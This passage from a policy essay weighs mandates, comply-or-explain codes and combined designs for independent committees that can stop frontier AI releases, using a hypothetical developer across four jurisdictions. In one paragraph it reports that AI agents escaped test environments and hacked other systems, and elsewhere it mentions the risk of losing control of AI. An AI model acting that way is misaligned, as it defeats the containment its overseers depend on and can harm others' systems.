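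This minimum would protect the power to stop a release while letting developers experiment with the rest. OpenAI could keep its committee inside the nonprofit. Anthropic would have to give a veto to the trust or to a group of non-executive directors. The SEC kept its ban on executive officers in all its exceptions for foreign boards, which suggests that such a minimum can work alongside foreign law.

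### Who reads the explanation and can act

Unlike a comply-or-explain code, a mandate does not depend on anyone reading companies' explanations, but someone has to enforce it. A stock exchange cannot threaten to delist OpenAI while it is unlisted, so a mandate for developers would need a regulator or an attorney general who could go to court.

The attorneys general say they are prepared to do that. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, quotes Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings saying "we are not shy to go into the courtroom". The California memorandum also lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, which would help with a likely shortage of expertise. But that clause covers corporate changes, such as a new controlling owner, not whether a model was safe to release.

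A code would depend much more on the regulator's skill. An official who cannot tell a sound alternative from a merely plausible one will accept technical-sounding boilerplate. Outside assessors could help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR, that will evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company, and Anthropic has given METR staff similar access. These assessors see more than any investor does but cannot block a release. A regulator might have that power, but it would see mainly what the developer sent, so requiring developers to attach an assessor's opinion to each explanation would give it some of the knowledge it lacks.

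The combined design leaves the regulator less to judge, because no explanation would excuse a developer that fell below the minimum. But the regulator would have to decide which foreign bodies were good enough, and the SEC's rule contains no procedure for doing so that it could copy.

### Whether the people harmed are shareholders

Under the British and Japanese codes, investors judge companies' explanations for not complying because bad accounts cost them money. But a dangerous AI model could mostly harm people who own no shares in its developer.

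Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical San Francisco developer from the previous section, is worth $50 billion. A committee's review would delay its next model by a month and cost it $100 million. The review would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing an accident that causes $1 trillion of damage.

- Expected benefit to everyone: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion
- Expected benefit to shareholders: at most 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

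The review's benefit to society is ten times its cost, but its benefit to Tarn's shareholders is at most half its cost, because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth. So even a well-informed investor could reasonably accept a poor excuse for skipping the review.

Some real shareholders have further reasons to want fast releases. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, and Zinner reports that Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock in November. A supplier that owns shares in a developer can gain from both the shares and its sales when the developer trains larger models. Other investors may tire of waiting, since The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns billions.

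The public benefit corporation form offers limited protection. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance that benefit against profit.

Making the committee independent of management does not by itself solve this problem under any of the three designs. An independent director of an ordinary company still owes duties to the company and its shareholders, and could vote to release Tarn's model based on the arithmetic above. OpenAI's directors could not vote on that basis, because on safety matters they may consider only the mission. Lawmakers could put a similar duty into a mandate or a legal minimum. A code could recommend that directors consider the public, but it could not change their legal duties.

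### Whether a bad departure can be reversed

A company can correct false accounts it has published, although the correction may come too late for its creditors. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve copies of weights it has published.

Annual explanations are therefore too slow. If Tarn released a model in April without a committee's approval and explained this in its annual report the following March, it would be too late for a regulator to prevent the release. California's law has a smaller version of this problem, because a developer can drop a promise from its safety framework and publish its justification up to 30 days later. A code for developers would have to require the explanation before release and give the regulator time to object. Such a code would work much like a licence, at least for developers without a committee.

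Deciding at release may also be too late. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A committee that votes only on releases has no say over a model still in testing. OpenAI's committee oversees development as well as deployment, so it could in principle step in earlier.

Wrongly blocking a model is usually easier to correct than wrongly releasing one. The committee can approve the model a month later, although the people it would have helped have to wait. This favours making the committee's power to stop a release mandatory. It is a much weaker argument for a mandatory committee size, because a committee of two can recruit a third member at any time.

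### Whether good practice is settled enough to fix in law

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) discusses whether to regulate frontier AI through broad principles or specific rules. For a committee, a principle might be that commercial pressure should not decide whether a model is safe. A rule might be that the committee needs three directors, none of whom takes fees from the company. The paper offers a framework for deciding the maximum level of detail for a requirement and who should specify it, and applies it to nine safety practices, such as model evaluations and securing model weights. Board committees are not among the nine, but the same questions help to identify which committee requirements lawmakers could set now and which they could not.

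A specific rule can work for independence from management. A legislature could copy the definitions that exchanges and regulators already use for audit committees, as long as it avoided details that fit only one structure, such as which board the members must sit on.

The standard for approving a model is much less settled. An audit committee compares the accounts with published accounting standards, but a release committee has no comparable standards to use. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, compares an unsafe model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Engineers know how to test brakes, but Barez warns that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. METR had similar doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Even a fully independent committee using the best available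 tests could therefore approve a dangerous model.

Developers' internal organisation changes quickly too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. If a law had required the committee to consult that team by name, there would now be a legal dispute over whether the team still existed.

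One reply is that practice may not settle in time. Congress wrote independent audit committees into federal law 24 years after the New York Stock Exchange first required them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026, thinks there is a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cites OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though he considers the timing extremely uncertain. If the prediction is roughly right, lawmakers who wait for experience could regulate only after the most important decisions have been made.

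Christiano also wants the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify that a committee exists, but that reveals little about what it does. A code could recommend that developers publish how many models the committee had reviewed, delayed and stopped, and why. That would have shown whether OpenAI's committee was responsible for the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. Even so, a committee that never stopped a model might be weak, or its developer might withdraw risky models before asking for approval.

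### Tarn in four countries

Suppose Tarn is a Delaware corporation listed in New York. It wholly owns three unlisted companies. Tarn Ireland sells to European customers, Tarn Japan sells to Japanese ones, and Tarn London runs a laboratory that trains and tests models.

| Company | Committee or similar body it needs today | Rule on who approves a model |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware parent | Independent audit committee | None; it must publish its governance practices in California, and in New York from 2027 |
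| Tarn Ireland | If it is large, an audit committee or a published reason for not having one | None; the EU Code of Practice presumes that a board committee is adequate |
| Tarn Japan | If it is large, an outside auditor and at least one kansayaku | None |
| Tarn London | None | None |

Under section 167 of Ireland's Companies Act 2014, a large company must set up an audit committee or explain in its directors' report why it has decided not to, even if it has no outside investors. Tarn Ireland could explain that its parent's committee oversees the whole group's accounts. That may be a good reason, but any subsidiary could give the same one.

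In Japan, a large company whose articles restrict the transfer of its shares needs a kansayaku but no kansayaku board, so the requirement that outsiders hold half the seats does not apply. In the UK, the binding audit committee rule and the UK Code apply to listed companies, and Tarn London is not listed. Only the American rule therefore firmly requires a board committee anywhere in the group, and that committee checks the accounts, so Tarn's chief executive and head of research can still release a model after deciding between themselves that it is safe.

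An American mandate would end that by requiring the parent to give its independent directors a veto. Because the parent controls the models, their veto would also bind the subsidiaries.

If the EU, Japan and the UK each passed a uniform mandate requiring a committee in the local company, Tarn would need four committees for one model. If the American committee approved a model and the Irish one refused, Tarn could hold it back in Europe while Japanese customers used it. Tarn could also replace the Irish directors, because a parent elects the board of a company it wholly owns. So a subsidiary's committee can be independent of local management but hardly of the parent. The EU's audit rules already avoid some of this duplication by letting member states exempt subsidiaries when the group has a qualifying committee.

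Under a code in each country, Tarn might keep its present arrangement and tell all four regulators:

> We have no release committee, because our chief executive and head of research understand our models best. Three outside assessors review each model before release and can delay it by 30 days.

The first sentence is a weak reason, since the two people who understand the models best also gain most from releasing them. The second describes a real safeguard. The European Commission might accept it, while a British regulator might think 30 days too short. Tarn would then need a committee for its London work alone, or would set one up for the whole group to avoid running two systems. But separate regulators could also catch more inconsistencies in what a developer reports. If Tarn told the Commission that the assessors could delay a release but left the assessors out of its Californian framework,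 officials could ask which account was true.

The combined design would let Tarn set up one body at the parent and ask the other three jurisdictions to recognise it. If they used conditions like the SEC's, they would ask whether the United States had standards for the body's independence. Neither federal law nor California's sets such standards for a body that oversees AI safety, so recognition would help Tarn only after the United States had adopted minimum standards of its own. OpenAI could point to its agreements with two attorneys general, but these cover a single company and are strict mainly about the committee's chair.

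### Where Tarn would move

Tarn's incentive to move depends on what brings it under a rule. If a rule applied to companies incorporated in Delaware, Tarn could reincorporate in another state without moving any employees. If it applied to companies listed in New York, Tarn could stay private or list elsewhere, though that might be expensive. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share offering and a concurrent private sale, according to Zinner, and few boards would give up that much money to avoid having an audit committee.

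If a British rule applied only to developers that train models in Britain, Tarn would have a reason to close its London laboratory. Some staff would refuse to leave, but Britain could lose the laboratory and any oversight of it. A rule that applies to every developer selling in a market, as the EU's AI Act does, is much harder to escape, because Tarn would have to give up its customers there.

Under the memorandum, OpenAI's nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. The requirement gives the attorney general time to object but does not forbid the move.

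Recognising foreign bodies would give Tarn an incentive to move its parent company to a country with very weak minimum requirements and ask every other regulator to accept the body it set up there. The SEC faces a similar difficulty with Cayman Islands companies whose shares trade almost entirely in the United States. Regulators could respond by approving countries one at a time, but a government left off the list would probably object and might refuse to recognise American committees in return.

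Under separate national codes, Tarn could launch first in the country whose regulator most readily accepted its explanation, without having to move there. If that country were Japan, Japanese companies might build the model into products that Europeans use before the Commission had finished reading Tarn's explanation.
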